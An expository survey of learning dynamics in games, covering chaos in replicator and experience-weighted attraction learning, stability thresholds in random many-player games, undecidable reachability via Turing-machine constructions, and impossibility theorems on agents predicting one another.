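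In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer simulated replicator learners in a family of rock, paper, scissors games and found chaos in the zero-sum versions, as Cheung and Piliouras (2019) recount in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that each path still keeps returning almost exactly to its starting point, much as in matching pennies. In the long run, the players also earn what they would have earned at the equilibrium.

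To find out whether chaotic learning is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011; journal version 2013) generated games at random in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. Each game had two players with 50 possible moves each, so the state had 98 dimensions. In some games both players settled on fixed strategies. In many others their strategies cycled or became chaotic. In the most complicated cases, a move was played often in bursts, separated by long periods in which its probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷².

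Galla and Farmer also estimated the dimension of the attractors, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the state can vary once it has settled into its long-run pattern. When the dimension is low, a player can exploit an opponent by finding a similar moment in the past and checking what happened next. This becomes impractical as the dimension rises. If a useful match must lie within a tenth of the full range in every direction, a player needs about 100 past records in two dimensions and about 10²⁰ in twenty. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable, because any learning rule would end in high-dimensional chaos.

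That claim is much stronger than their simulations can support. A different rule would change both players' behaviour and therefore the attractor, so the failure of one rule is only indirect evidence about the others.

### Experience-weighted attraction

Galla and Farmer's players use a version of experience-weighted attraction learning, which the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho developed to describe how people learn in games. Each player keeps a score Qᵢ, known as an attraction, for every action i. After each round, the scores and the probabilities xᵢ change as follows:

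Qᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + (expected payoff of action i at time t)

xᵢ(t+1) = e^(βQᵢ(t)) / (sum of e^(βQₖ(t)) over all actions k)

The memory loss α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a payoff keeps 90 per cent of its weight after one round and about 35 per cent after ten. With α = 0, players never forget, and the rule becomes multiplicative weights. The intensity of choice β measures how strongly players favour actions with higher scores. With β = 0 they choose completely at random, and with a very large β they almost always choose the action with the highest score.

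A simple case shows why the ratio α/β matters. If one action earns d more than another in every round, the gap between their scores grows to d/α, where forgetting cancels each new gain. The player then chooses the better action e^(βd/α) times as often as the other. With d = 1, this is about 148 times as often when α/β = 0.2, but only 1.65 times when α/β = 2.

For small α and β, the rule is close to the continuous replicator equation with an extra term, −(α/β) ln xᵢ, in the growth rate of each action's share. The extra term comes from forgetting and acts like friction. It is largest for rare actions, so it pushes the player back toward an even mix.

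### The stability boundary

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended this work from two players to any number p. They drew the payoffs at random from a normal distribution and kept them fixed while the players learned. For any outcome of the game, the payoffs of two different players have a correlation of Γ/(p − 1). At Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated. At Γ = −1 they always add up to zero, so the players compete directly, and at Γ = p − 1 every player receives the same payoff.

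Simulating large games of this kind is impractical. For a game with ten players who each have ten actions, a computer would have to store 100 billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues instead used methods from the physics of disordered materials to calculate when learning settles down in games with a very large number of actions, N.

The calculation is fairly short at Γ = 0. Measure each probability as a multiple of the even share 1/N, so that the average is 1, and let q be the average of the squares. If players mix evenly, q = 1, and q rises as their strategies become more uneven. The argument then has three steps:

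- Some actions have a higher expected payoff than others. Across actions, these payoffs follow a normal distribution with variance q^(p−1), so uneven play by the opponents makes the differences larger.
- Where learning has settled, ln xᵢ equals the expected payoff multiplied by β/α, minus a constant. The logarithms of the probabilities therefore have variance (β/α)² q^(p−1).
- A quantity whose logarithm is normal with variance s², and whose mean is 1, has a mean square of e^(s²). Therefore q = exp[(β/α)² q^(p−1)].

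Now write u for (p − 1)(β/α)² q^(p−1). Raising both sides of the last equation to the power p − 1 gives q^(p−1) = e^u, and so

u e^(−u) = (p − 1)(β/α)²

The left-hand side can never exceed 1/e, which it reaches at u = 1. If the right-hand side is larger than that, learning has no resting point of this kind. Uneven play creates larger payoff differences, which make play still more uneven, and forgetting is too weak to stop the process. A unique stable equilibrium therefore requires

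α/β > √(e(p − 1))

The threshold is about 1.65 for 2 players, 4.9 for 10 and 16.4 for 100, so the unstable region extends to higher values of α/β as players join. The paper's main text also states this, but one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

To meet these thresholds, players must be largely indifferent to differences in payoff. Suppose one action is better than another by one standard deviation of the payoffs that actions earn against evenly mixing opponents. At the threshold, a player in a two-player game chooses the better action about 1.8 times as often as the other, and a player in a 100-player game chooses it only 1.06 times as often. The stable point is not quite a Nash equilibrium. In an earlier version of the paper, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) note that it becomes one only as α approaches zero, where learning is least likely to settle.

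When many opponents mix over many actions, each action's expected payoff averages over a huge number of outcomes, so the differences between actions become tiny. Sanders and colleagues compensate by dividing β by √(N^(p−1)) before using it in the formula, because players who ignored such small differences would choose at random. Without this adjustment, the threshold for games with 50 actions is 0.23 for two players and 0.047 for three. Adding players therefore makes learning less stable only if the players become more sensitive to payoffs as the differences shrink, since players with a fixed sensitivity would move toward random choice.

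The formula gives only the boundary at which a unique stable equilibrium is lost. The behavior beyond it is not necessarily chaotic and depends mainly on Γ. When payoffs are positively correlated, the players usually reach one of many equilibria, depending on where they start. Cycles are common near Γ = 0, and chaos is common when payoffs are negatively correlated and memory is long. In simulations of three players with 20 actions each and Γ = −0.5, Sanders and colleagues found a cycle at α = 0.038, low-dimensional chaos at 0.037 and high-dimensional chaos at 0.01.

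For negative Γ, the boundary had to be found numerically. Two players in a zero-sum game settle down if there is any memory loss, but three or more players fail to settle down over a range of α/β. As the number of players grows, the boundary approaches √(e(p − 1)) for every Γ from −1 to 0.

The simulations agree well with the theory for two players with 50 actions. For five players with four actions each, the theory predicts instability in some cases where the simulated players settled. The evidence for chaos is less direct than the evidence for instability. Sanders and colleagues classed a run as chaotic if it had not reached a fixed point or a cycle after 500,000 steps, but some runs look chaotic for a long time before suddenly settling. They also calculated Lyapunov exponents, which they say confirmed that most of the runs were chaotic. However, numerical problems affected some of these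 calculations, and they did not publish the results.

### Learning in discrete rounds

The boundary applies to learning in very small steps. Larger steps can cause instability by themselves, even in matching pennies. Cheung and Piliouras study this using multiplicative weights without forgetting. They track each player's running total of payoffs for each action instead of the probabilities of choosing each action.

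In matching pennies, let a be the lead of heads over tails in the first player's totals, and b the same lead for the second player. With step size ε, each round changes them to

a + ε(4y − 2) and b − ε(4x − 2)

where x = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and y = 1/(1 + e^(−b)) are the probabilities of heads. A forecaster who doesn't know the exact starting point can draw a small patch around all the possible values of a and b. In each round, the area of this patch grows by a factor of

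1 + 16ε²H

where H = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is the quantity that stays constant when the players learn continuously. At the equilibrium H is 1/16, so a step size of 0.1 makes the area grow by 1 per cent a round. The width of the patch then doubles about every 140 rounds. At that rate, an error of one in a million would take some 2,300 rounds to reach one tenth.

Cheung and Piliouras prove that the same kind of exponential growth occurs in every two-player zero-sum game, except trivial ones in which each player has an action that is always best. They extend the result to networks of many players and to a broad family of no-regret learning rules. The time a small error takes to double, which they call the Lyapunov time, is at most proportional to 1/ε².

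Cheung and Piliouras conclude that nobody can meaningfully predict day-to-day play in zero-sum games, which goes further than the theorem. The growth is exponential only while every action keeps at least some minimum probability, and the players do not stay in that region. Each running total can change by at most ε per round, so the patch cannot grow exponentially forever. They use this fact to prove that some starting points in any patch lead toward the edges, where H is close to zero and growth is slow. Near the edges, a large error in the totals may make little immediate difference to play. If heads leads by 9.2 instead of 6.9, its probability is 0.9999 instead of 0.999, though the player will take longer to switch back to tails.

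Their definition of chaos is therefore weaker than the usual one, which also requires the state to remain in a bounded region. Errors also grow exponentially in a simple outward spiral. But large steps can produce chaos in the stronger sense too. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found it with experience-weighted attraction in games with only two players and two actions, when the players learned quickly and their best replies cycled, as in matching pennies. The argument about paths in a square doesn't rule this out, because a state that moves in jumps can cross its earlier path.

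Even agents with closely aligned interests can become chaotic. Bielawski and colleagues model a very large population that repeatedly chooses between two roads, each of which gets slower as more drivers use it. All the drivers want to avoid congestion. Let x be the share on the first road, b the share at which both roads are equally slow, and a the drivers' learning rate. If all drivers are alike, the share in the next round is

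x′ = x / [x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − b))]

Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the deviation from b by 1 − ab(1 − b), so the deviation shrinks only if ab(1 − b) is less than 2. With b = 0.3, the learning rate must be below about 9.5. At a learning rate of 20, a share that starts at 31 per cent moves to 26.9, then 40.6, then 7.5 per cent, because the drivers overreact to each round's congestion.

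Overshooting alone could lead to a regular cycle. Bielawski and colleagues prove that the system becomes chaotic if the roads differ in how quickly they get congested and all the drivers learn fast enough, even when drivers differ in their learning rates and starting habits. The average travel time is then higher than at the equilibrium the drivers would reach if they all learned slowly enough.

### How far the results reach

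Sanders and colleagues study random games, and real games may differ from them. A similar problem arose in ecology in the 1970s, when Robert May showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they are presumably not typical of random ones, and ecologists are still working out why.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, look for a feature researchers could use to judge a particular game. They suppose that two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move. Play settles into either a Nash equilibrium, where the two moves are best replies to each other, or a cycle. Only one in eight random games with two moves per player has a cycle, but with 30 moves and uncorrelated payoffs the share is 84 per cent. Competition also makes cycles more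 common. With ten moves and a payoff correlation of −0.7, only 2.7 per cent of games have no cycles.

To test whether the cycles matter for more realistic learners, they simulated six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player. They estimated how often learning would fail to settle by dividing the number of moves per player that belong to cycles by the sum of that number and the number of equilibria. A game with one equilibrium and one cycle of two moves per player, for example, scores two thirds. The scores predicted the average rate of failure for all six rules with an R² above 0.75, but could not determine what would happen in any single game.

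This is useful evidence that failure to settle does not depend on one learning rule, but it is weaker evidence about chaos, because under three of the six rules, including the replicator rule, the players' memory never fades and the unstable runs typically went through cycles that took longer and longer to complete. The two-player results also do not show how many real games have cycles of best replies. People designed the rules of traffic, auctions and markets, and Pangallo and colleagues say it is far from obvious whether these games resemble random ones.

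Small changes in procedure can matter as much as the payoffs. Wiese and Heinrich (2021) show in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* that the share of random games in which best replies lead to an equilibrium falls toward zero as the number of players or actions grows. But Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) find in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that the result depends on the order of play. In large games, players who take turns in a fixed order almost never reach a pure-strategy equilibrium, while players who move in a random order almost always reach one if one exists.

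Designers can also choose learning rules that are more likely to settle. Cheung and Piliouras mention "optimistic" methods, which adjust each step by looking ahead and converge in some zero-sum games where ordinary methods do not. However, optimistic methods can settle at points that are not Nash equilibria. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge in the 2016 version of their paper that they studied only one family of learning rules and that resolving the question will take more work.

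Galla and Farmer compared their model with values of α and β that economists had estimated from laboratory experiments, and found that real players may be near or within the chaotic region. Most of those experiments used games with only a few moves, though, so applying the estimates to a game with 50 moves is a large extrapolation.

### Chaos without open-endedness

In all these models, the players' probabilities change, but the available actions and their payoffs stay fixed. In Galla and Farmer's games, a move that falls to a probability of 10⁻⁷² and later becomes popular may look like an invention to an observer who has never seen it played. But the move was available from the start, and because each player has only 50 moves, each can surprise an observer in this way at most 50 times.

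An observer who examines the probabilities with unlimited precision may never see the same state twice. This satisfies Sigaud and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, but only trivially, as a loop in matching pennies can.

The forecast horizon also limits how much novelty chaos can provide under Hughes and colleagues' definition, which requires later artefacts to be harder to predict than earlier ones. If an observer measures the present state slightly inaccurately, the expected prediction error grows quickly at first. It levels off beyond the horizon because the observer can still predict how often the system visits each part of its attractor. With an exponent of 0.1 and an initial error of one in a million, the state 10,000 rounds ahead is barely harder to predict than the state 1,000 rounds ahead.

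Play on a chaotic attractor can therefore remain unpredictable forever without giving the players any new moves. If one of them invented a fifty-first move, the payoff table would need a new row, and the old attractor and its Lyapunov exponent might no longer describe the game.

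## Questions about learning that no algorithm can settle

For some games, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the players' strategies will ever enter a given region, even with full information about the payoffs, the learning rule and the starting state. This is a reachability problem, and it concerns the whole future of play. Predicting a chaotic learner's strategy at a single later round is different, because someone with the exact starting state could calculate it.

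### The halting problem

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that theorists still use. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that scans one cell at a time. A finite table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which internal state the machine enters next. The machine stops if it enters a halting state. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine.

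The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text, and does the opposite. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. When D receives its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong, so H can't exist.

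A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Each question still has an answer, which people can sometimes find. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians may one day settle. Running a program will eventually show that it stops, if it does, but cannot show that it never will. A proof might, but Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) note in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that for every formal system of mathematics, there is some program that runs forever but cannot be proved to do so within that system.

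### Perfect knowledge of the start

The physicist Cristopher Moore applied this idea to moving systems in 1990. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) summarises his argument that a physical system with as few as three degrees of freedom can compute anything a Turing machine can. The system's long-run behaviour is then undecidable even if its starting state is known exactly, whereas chaos hampers prediction only when the starting state is known imprecisely.

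Better measurements extend the forecast of a chaotic system, but they don't make an undecidable question decidable. Undecidability doesn't limit how far ahead a system can be forecast, because it affects only questions without a time limit.

Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) point out in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* that forecasters who can't predict next week's rain can still give a good estimate of the range of temperatures next September. But in a system that can simulate a Turing machine, even such long-run statistics may be impossible to compute. In *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, Delvenne, Kůrka and Blondel construct a system that is both chaotic and capable of universal computation.

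### Turning a computer into a game

Andrade and colleagues prove that replicator learners can simulate a universal Turing machine. Both players have the same payoff table and start with the same strategy, so their strategies always change in the same way and one list of probabilities describes both. The proof converts the machine into a game in several stages.

The first stage turns the tape into numbers. Suppose the tape contains the digits 3, 5 and 2, with blanks (written as 0) everywhere else, and the head is on the 5. One number, 25, records the digit under the head and those to its right, with the head's digit in the units place. Another number, 3, records the digits to the left of the head. If the machine replaces the 5 with a 7 and moves right, the numbers become 2 and 37. A third number identifies the machine's internal state, so three whole numbers give the machine's full configuration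 at any step.

The next stage replaces the machine's jumps with smooth motion. Daniel Graça, Manuel Campagnolo and Jorge Buescu had already found polynomial differential equations whose solutions simulate a Turing machine. Three of the variables stay close to the three whole numbers for half a unit of time, then move to the numbers for the next step. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2021), in *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore*, added a variable that acts as a clock. For a universal machine, the resulting system has 17 variables and polynomials of degree 56.

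Unlike probabilities, these variables can grow without limit. Cardona and colleagues therefore map the 17-dimensional space onto a 17-dimensional sphere, so that points far from the origin end up near the north pole. They also slow the motion so that it remains well defined at the pole, where it stops. The result is a polynomial flow of degree 58, which gives the direction and speed of motion at each point on the sphere. For any program and input, they can specify a starting point and a region such that the path from that point enters the region if and only if the program halts with a given output. They were studying the equations of fluid motion.

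Andrade and colleagues place this sphere in an 18-dimensional space and shift it so that all its coordinates are positive. They can then write the flow as a generalised Lotka–Volterra system. In the original Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe interacting species, each species' growth rate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the population sizes. The generalised version also allows products of powers, such as x₁²x₃, in the growth rate. Any polynomial system with positive variables fits this form, because dividing the polynomial for dxᵢ/dt by xᵢ gives the growth rate of xᵢ.

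The last stage converts the generalised system into replicator learning by treating each product of powers as a separate quantity. A system with one variable shows how this works:

dx/dt = x(1 − x²)

Let z = x². Then dz/dt = 2x(dx/dt) = 2z(1 − z), so the relative growth rate of z, 2(1 − z), no longer contains a square. Now consider a game in which action A earns 2 against B and −2 against A, while action B always earns 0. Let b be B's share and let z be A's share divided by b. Under the replicator equation, the relative growth rate of z is A's payoff minus B's, which is 2b(1 − z). This differs from the earlier rate only by the factor b, which is always positive and so affects only how fast z moves along its path. The point x = 1, where the original system rests, corresponds to an even mix of A and B.

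The full construction needs one action for each product of powers, plus one extra action that plays the part of B. A polynomial of degree 58 in 18 variables has at most "76 choose 18" terms, the number of ways to choose 18 items from 76. Andrade and colleagues therefore put the number of actions at no more than

(76 choose 18) + 1 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁷

A payoff table of that size would have about 1.6 × 10³⁴ entries. The count leaves out some terms that can appear when each polynomial is divided by its own variable, and including them could raise the limit about fivefold. But the limit is probably loose, as Andrade and colleagues acknowledge, because a simpler flow might work just as well.

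Reachability is undecidable for this game, because an algorithm that could always determine whether replicator learners will reach a given region would also solve the halting problem. Since replicator learning is a no-regret method, good long-run performance doesn't guarantee that such questions have a computable answer. The result doesn't cover every game or every no-regret rule. In matching pennies, for example, the conserved quantity H makes the long-run path easy to work out.

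### Reaching a region and settling down

Andrade and colleagues then conclude that it is undecidable whether learning converges to an equilibrium, because convergence is a special case of reachability. This doesn't follow without a further argument, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be easy. For example, the halting problem is trivial for programs without loops or recursion.

The construction doesn't provide the missing argument. The clock keeps rising whether or not the machine halts, so every path that simulates a machine eventually approaches the north pole. In the game, the pole corresponds to a strategy that gives every action positive probability. Replicator learners can stay at such a strategy only if all the actions earn the same payoff, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. All the learners that simulate machines therefore converge to the same equilibrium, and the undecidable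 question is whether they pass through a particular region on the way.

Learners that start from other points in the game may behave differently, and another construction might make convergence itself undecidable. *Turing-Completeness and Undecidability in Coupled Nonlinear Optical Resonators* (2025) describes a similar construction, in which networks of optical devices settle into a steady state or a regular oscillation when the simulated machine halts.

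Piliouras, who worked on the Turing-completeness proof, has since helped develop a different explanation of why learning so often fails to find equilibria. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that rules that always converge exist for almost all two-player games, except those with certain numerical coincidences in their payoffs. One such rule moves the players in a straight line toward an equilibrium chosen in advance. But the players must find that equilibrium before they can take the first step, and nobody knows a fast way to do this in general.

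Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no learning rule can both converge in every game and have steps that are quick to compute, unless there is a fast general method for finding equilibria. They have proved versions of this for particular kinds of rule. This obstacle is intractability, where an algorithm exists but may take far too long, rather than undecidability, where no algorithm exists.

### Exact numbers and discrete rounds

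The sphere has only 17 dimensions, but the Turing machine's tape can grow without limit. The simulation records a longer tape by using more decimal places. If one of the numbers that record the tape has 20 digits, for example, changing it by 1 moves the corresponding point on the sphere by at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁸ of the sphere's radius. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) gives the rule of thumb that simulations of this kind need a precision of roughly 2⁻ⁿ for a tape of length n.

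By the tenth step of the computation, the flow near the pole has also slowed by a factor of more than 10⁹⁵. This does not affect whether a path ever reaches a region, but nobody could wait for such a computation to finish.

Even slight noise would scramble the distant decimal places. Braverman and colleagues prove that if a system moves within a bounded space and receives a small random push at every step, its long-run statistics are computable for almost every size of push, even if they were uncomputable without noise. They explain informally that noise limits how many states an observer can reliably tell apart, so the system behaves like a computer with limited memory. They conjecture that noise removes uncomputable behaviour from every system with finitely many dimensions. Noise can therefore make a chaotic system's long-run statistics easier to compute, even though it makes the system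 harder to forecast in the short run.

Practical learning algorithms also work in separate rounds, whereas the proof requires continuous time. Andrade and colleagues tried to extend it to multiplicative weights, the discrete counterpart of replicator learning. Each round introduces a small error that can grow exponentially. Smaller steps keep the discrete and continuous versions close for any fixed period, but nobody can choose that period in advance without knowing how long the machine will run. Their result therefore covers only machines whose halting can be settled within a preset number of steps. Any question about such a machine can be answered by running it for that long, so the result involves nothing undecidable.

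Systems that move in discrete steps can also be Turing complete. Cardona and colleagues constructed one by recording the position of their flow at regular intervals. This doesn't establish that multiplicative weights is Turing complete, which still appears to be an open question. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) gives a reason not to assume it is, by comparing three discrete rules that all approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink. In a simple congestion game with two actions, a biological rule always converges to a Nash equilibrium. A rule based on imitation can converge, cycle or become chaotic when the steps are large, and multiplicative weights becomes fully chaotic.

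A system with growing memory doesn't need exact real numbers to simulate every Turing machine. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reports that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can't simulate some Turing machines on their own with finite precision. An agent that combines transformers with a memory module can simulate them all. This result concerns what one agent can compute, not how several agents learn from one another. But if a group included such an agent with unlimited memory, the halting problem would apply to questions about what the group will eventually do.

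### Growth that never falls back

The undecidable game still has a fixed list of actions. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) ask, conversely, whether lasting growth in complexity requires undecidability. They study deterministic, computable systems, meaning that a program can compute the state at any time from the initial state. They also assume infinitely many possible states, so the system need not repeat itself.

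Their basic definition of open-ended evolution requires only that every state has a more complex successor at some later time. The machine that counts forever meets it under many measures of complexity. Strong open-ended evolution also rules out large falls. If C(nᵢ) is the complexity of the i-th state in a sequence, then

C(nᵢ) ≤ C(nⱼ) + γ(j) whenever i ≤ j

where γ(j) is the largest fall allowed by step j. This allowance must grow more slowly than complexity itself, so that C(nⱼ) − γ(j) eventually rises above any given level and stays there.

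The result depends on measures that give random strings a low score. One of these, sophistication, divides a short description of an object into a program, which captures its structure, and data, which capture the rest, and counts only the length of the program. A million zeros score low because a very short program can print them. A million coin flips also score low, because almost all of their description is data that a short program can copy out. A second measure, coarse sophistication, is less sensitive to how close the description must be to the shortest possible one. The third, busy beaver logical depth, is based on how long it takes to produce an object from a short description.

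Hernández-Orozco and colleagues apply these measures to the times when a system is adapted to its environment. They call a system adapted if a short program can compute the environment from the system's current state. The environment may change, so a system can be adapted at some times and not at others. They prove that if the complexity of the adapted states shows strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can list the times at which they occur.

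The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits could take any number i and calculate the i-th adapted state. The program and the digits of i together would describe that state. We could also recover i from the state by running through the list until the state appears, so the state can't have a description much shorter than the shortest description of i.

Most numbers have no description much shorter than their digits. Fewer than one in a thousand binary strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits, because there are too few shorter programs. When i is one of these incompressible numbers, the 1,000-bit program and the digits of i form nearly the shortest possible description of the state. Only the program counts as structure, so the state's sophistication is at most about 1,000 bits. There are infinitely many such numbers, so complexity keeps falling back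 to about this level, however high it rises in between, which contradicts strong open-ended evolution.

The exact bound contains an extra term that grows like log log i. The term is only about 8 when i is 10¹⁰⁰, but it grows without limit. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues deal with it by skipping ever farther ahead in the list, so that any steady growth in complexity would outpace the term.

The same argument applies to a system's complete history, because the times 1, 2, 3 and so on are easy to list. Under these measures, the complete history of a computable system therefore never shows strong open-ended evolution. Only a selection of its states can, and no algorithm can make that selection. An observer could calculate any state but would have no general method for finding the adapted ones.

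The theorem establishes that strong open-ended evolution implies undecidability, but undecidability doesn't imply growth in complexity. Suppose a machine prints 0 once a second while it runs some program, and switches to printing 1 forever if the program stops. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether a 1 will appear, yet the machine only ever prints 0s and 1s.

Even in the direction it covers, the theorem depends on the measure of complexity. If the measure is the number of digits, even the fully predictable counting machine shows strong open-ended evolution, because its numbers never get shorter. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues would reject this measure because it gives random numbers high scores. They conjecture that their result holds for every adequate measure, but leave a formal definition of "adequate" to future work. They also acknowledge that an algorithm by the physicist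 Charles Bennett may be a counterexample, because it generates strings that score highly on his original version of logical depth.

The paper's only example of strong open-ended evolution is adapted from a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A program mutates repeatedly, and a mutant replaces the current program if it runs longer before stopping. The record running times become more complex without falling back. But a mutant that never stops must be rejected, and identifying all such mutants requires solving the halting problem. The example is therefore not computable, and the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not cover simulations such as Avida, because they run on computers with finite memory.

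### No shortcut

Computational irreducibility is a weaker limit on prediction than undecidability. A system is computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find its state after n steps is to carry out all n steps. Simulation still gives the answer, whereas no method solves every case of an undecidable problem. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured in the 1980s that most systems that can be simulated step by step have no general shortcut.

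Some learning processes do have shortcuts. Suppose a replicator learner in matching pennies tries to match an opponent who plays heads with a fixed probability of 70 per cent. Heads earns 0.8 more than tails on average, so the ratio of the learner's probability of heads to its probability of tails grows by a factor of e^(0.8t) by time t. This formula gives the ratio at time 1,000 without simulating the earlier steps. Nobody has found a comparable formula for the chaotic games that Galla and Farmer simulated, but that doesn't prove none exists.

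Computational irreducibility is hard to define precisely. Zwirn and Delahaye explain that it would be too strict to require every method of predicting a system to pass through the same states as the system itself. A program could calculate a slightly different state at each step and correct the difference at the end, avoiding the original states without saving any work. Speed alone is not a reliable test either, because it depends on the computer. To check whether a word reads the same backwards, a one-tape Turing machine needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the word's length, while a two-tape machine needs a number proportional to the length.

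Adding more tapes can at best reduce the number of steps to about its square root. Zwirn and Delahaye also show that no method can speed up a universal machine on all its programs by a factor much larger than the square of the logarithm of the running time. If one could, some problems would have faster solutions than another theorem allows. Particular programs may still have larger speedups.

Undecidability does not limit predictions about learners on an ordinary computer, because they have finitely many states, but irreducibility may. Consider two deterministic learners with 50 actions each, whose joint state is stored as 100 numbers of 64 bits. An algorithm can determine whether they will ever favour a particular action by running them until their state repeats. But 6,400 bits allow about 10¹⁹²⁶ different states, so the first repetition could be that many rounds away.

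## Agents that predict one another, and novelty that cannot be listed beforehand

An outside forecaster can study a pair of learners without affecting them. But co-adapting agents also forecast one another and act on their forecasts, so a forecast can change the event it is about. A separate difficulty is that agents can come up with something nobody had thought to describe.

### A forecast that defeats itself

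Suppose someone announces before a round of matching pennies that the first player, who wants the pennies to match, will play heads. If the second player believes this, their best choice is tails. The first player can work that out and plays tails too, so the forecast is false. Announcing tails fails in the same way. The forecaster might have been right if they had kept the forecast secret.

Announcing a probability of heads usually fails too, since any forecast above one half has the same effect as announcing heads, and any below it the same effect as announcing tails. A forecast of exactly one half gives neither player a reason to prefer either action, so it can be correct if both then play heads and tails with equal probability. A public forecast of the probability can therefore be correct, although a public forecast of the move would defeat itself. This requires the players to be at the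 equilibrium already, and players who start elsewhere would first have to learn to forecast each other.

### Beliefs that leave something out

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers two players who repeat a game forever, know each other's payoffs and care less about later rounds than earlier ones. Each starts with a belief that assigns a probability to every strategy the opponent might follow over the whole game. Each plays a best response to that belief and updates it by Bayes's rule. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that such players learn to predict each other if each belief gives some probability, however small, to what the opponent will actually do. Play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

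No belief can prepare a player for every opponent, though. For any rule that forecasts the opponent's next move from the moves so far, there is a strategy that plays heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails otherwise. The rule's forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round. The program D defeats the halting tester H in the same way.

Players must therefore leave some strategies out. Nachbar asks whether they can do so without, in effect, agreeing on an equilibrium beforehand. He gives each player a set of "conventional" strategies, such as all those that a program of limited length can carry out. The sets are neutral if they do not depend on the payoffs, treat players and actions alike, and include trivial variants of their members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. They must also include some pure strategies, and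 giving a player more actions must not shrink that player's set. For matching pennies and many other games, he proves that no beliefs over neutral sets can satisfy both of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the course of play whenever both use conventional strategies.
- Each player has a conventional strategy that is a best response to their belief.

To see why, suppose the first player's best response is a conventional pure strategy s. The second player could predict s's next move and always play the opposite, winning every round. This opposing strategy is only a relabelled copy of s, so neutrality makes it conventional too. But if the first player could learn to predict the opposing strategy, s would not be a best response, because s loses a point every round, while choosing each move with equal probability loses nothing on average.

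In a simple case, two players each believe that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. After each round, a player's best response to the updated belief is almost always to play either heads or tails with certainty, and this choice changes as evidence builds up, so neither player follows the kind of fixed-probability strategy that the other assumed.

Nachbar claims only that cautious beliefs can't guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction must fail. Nachbar (2003) extended the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, but Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that its requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only optimal play, rather than every conventional strategy. With the weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games,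 where players gain by making compatible choices.

### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) places no restrictions on the players' initial beliefs or on how they learn from the moves they observe, but it assumes that neither player knows the other's payoffs. The theorem starts with a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. Before play begins, every payoff changes by a small random amount, and each player sees only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, so at every point each maximises their expected payoff given their forecasts of the other's play.

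If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. Predicting here means giving roughly the right probabilities for the opponent's next move, so randomness in the opponent's moves would not by itself prevent prediction.

The proof is simplest for players who care only about the next round. If both play a definite move and both forecast well, each is choosing a best response to the other's move. Matching pennies has no such pair of moves, so at least one player must randomize. But a rational player randomizes only if both actions have the same expected payoff, which happens at one exact forecast probability. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, and a learning rule gives one forecast for each. If the payoffs are drawn at random, the chance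 that any of those forecasts equals the required probability is zero, and the same is true after any finite number of rounds. Foster and Young's proof for patient players is much longer because such players might use complicated conditional strategies.

Foster and Young conclude that the forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", which leaves open how large the fraction is.

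The argument depends heavily on perfect rationality. Its players switch from playing heads with certainty to playing tails with certainty because of a difference in the fifteenth decimal place, which few real learners would notice. Players who use experience-weighted attraction learning barely respond to such a difference. Sanders and colleagues found that two such players settle down in large zero-sum games if they have any memory loss. Each could then forecast the other well by expecting it to keep playing the same way.

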